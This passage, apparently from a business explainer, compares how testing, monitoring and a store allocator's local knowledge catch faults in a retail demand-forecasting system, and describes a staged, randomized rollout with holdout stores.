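| Forecasts are poor for small stores | Finds it if the retailer tests those stores separately | Finds it after enough weeks | Unlikely to notice from one store |
| Customers' habits change | Cannot find it | Finds it once errors grow | May notice early |
| Roadworks will close the street next week | Cannot find it | Finds it after the loss | Can correct the forecast in time |
| Past sales are low because shelves were empty | Misses it if the test data has the same fault | Finds it if the retailer also tracks empty shelves | Can find it if she remembers the shortage |

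Testing and monitoring are well suited to catching faults that recur across many decisions, while a person with local knowledge can catch a fault that affects only one. In the roadworks case, the allocator needs only a list of the model's inputs, which the retailer can provide without replacing its black box.

A staged trial limits the damage while a firm learns which faults it has. The retailer can first record the new system's recommendations while allocators work as before. This gives an estimate of *a* but not of *w* or *c*, because the allocators haven't seen the advice. It can then show them the recommendations for 20 randomly chosen stores, compare those stores' costs with the costs of other stores, and expand only if the results are good. Keeping a few stores on the old method after that lets the retailer tell whether poor winter results are due to the system or the weather.
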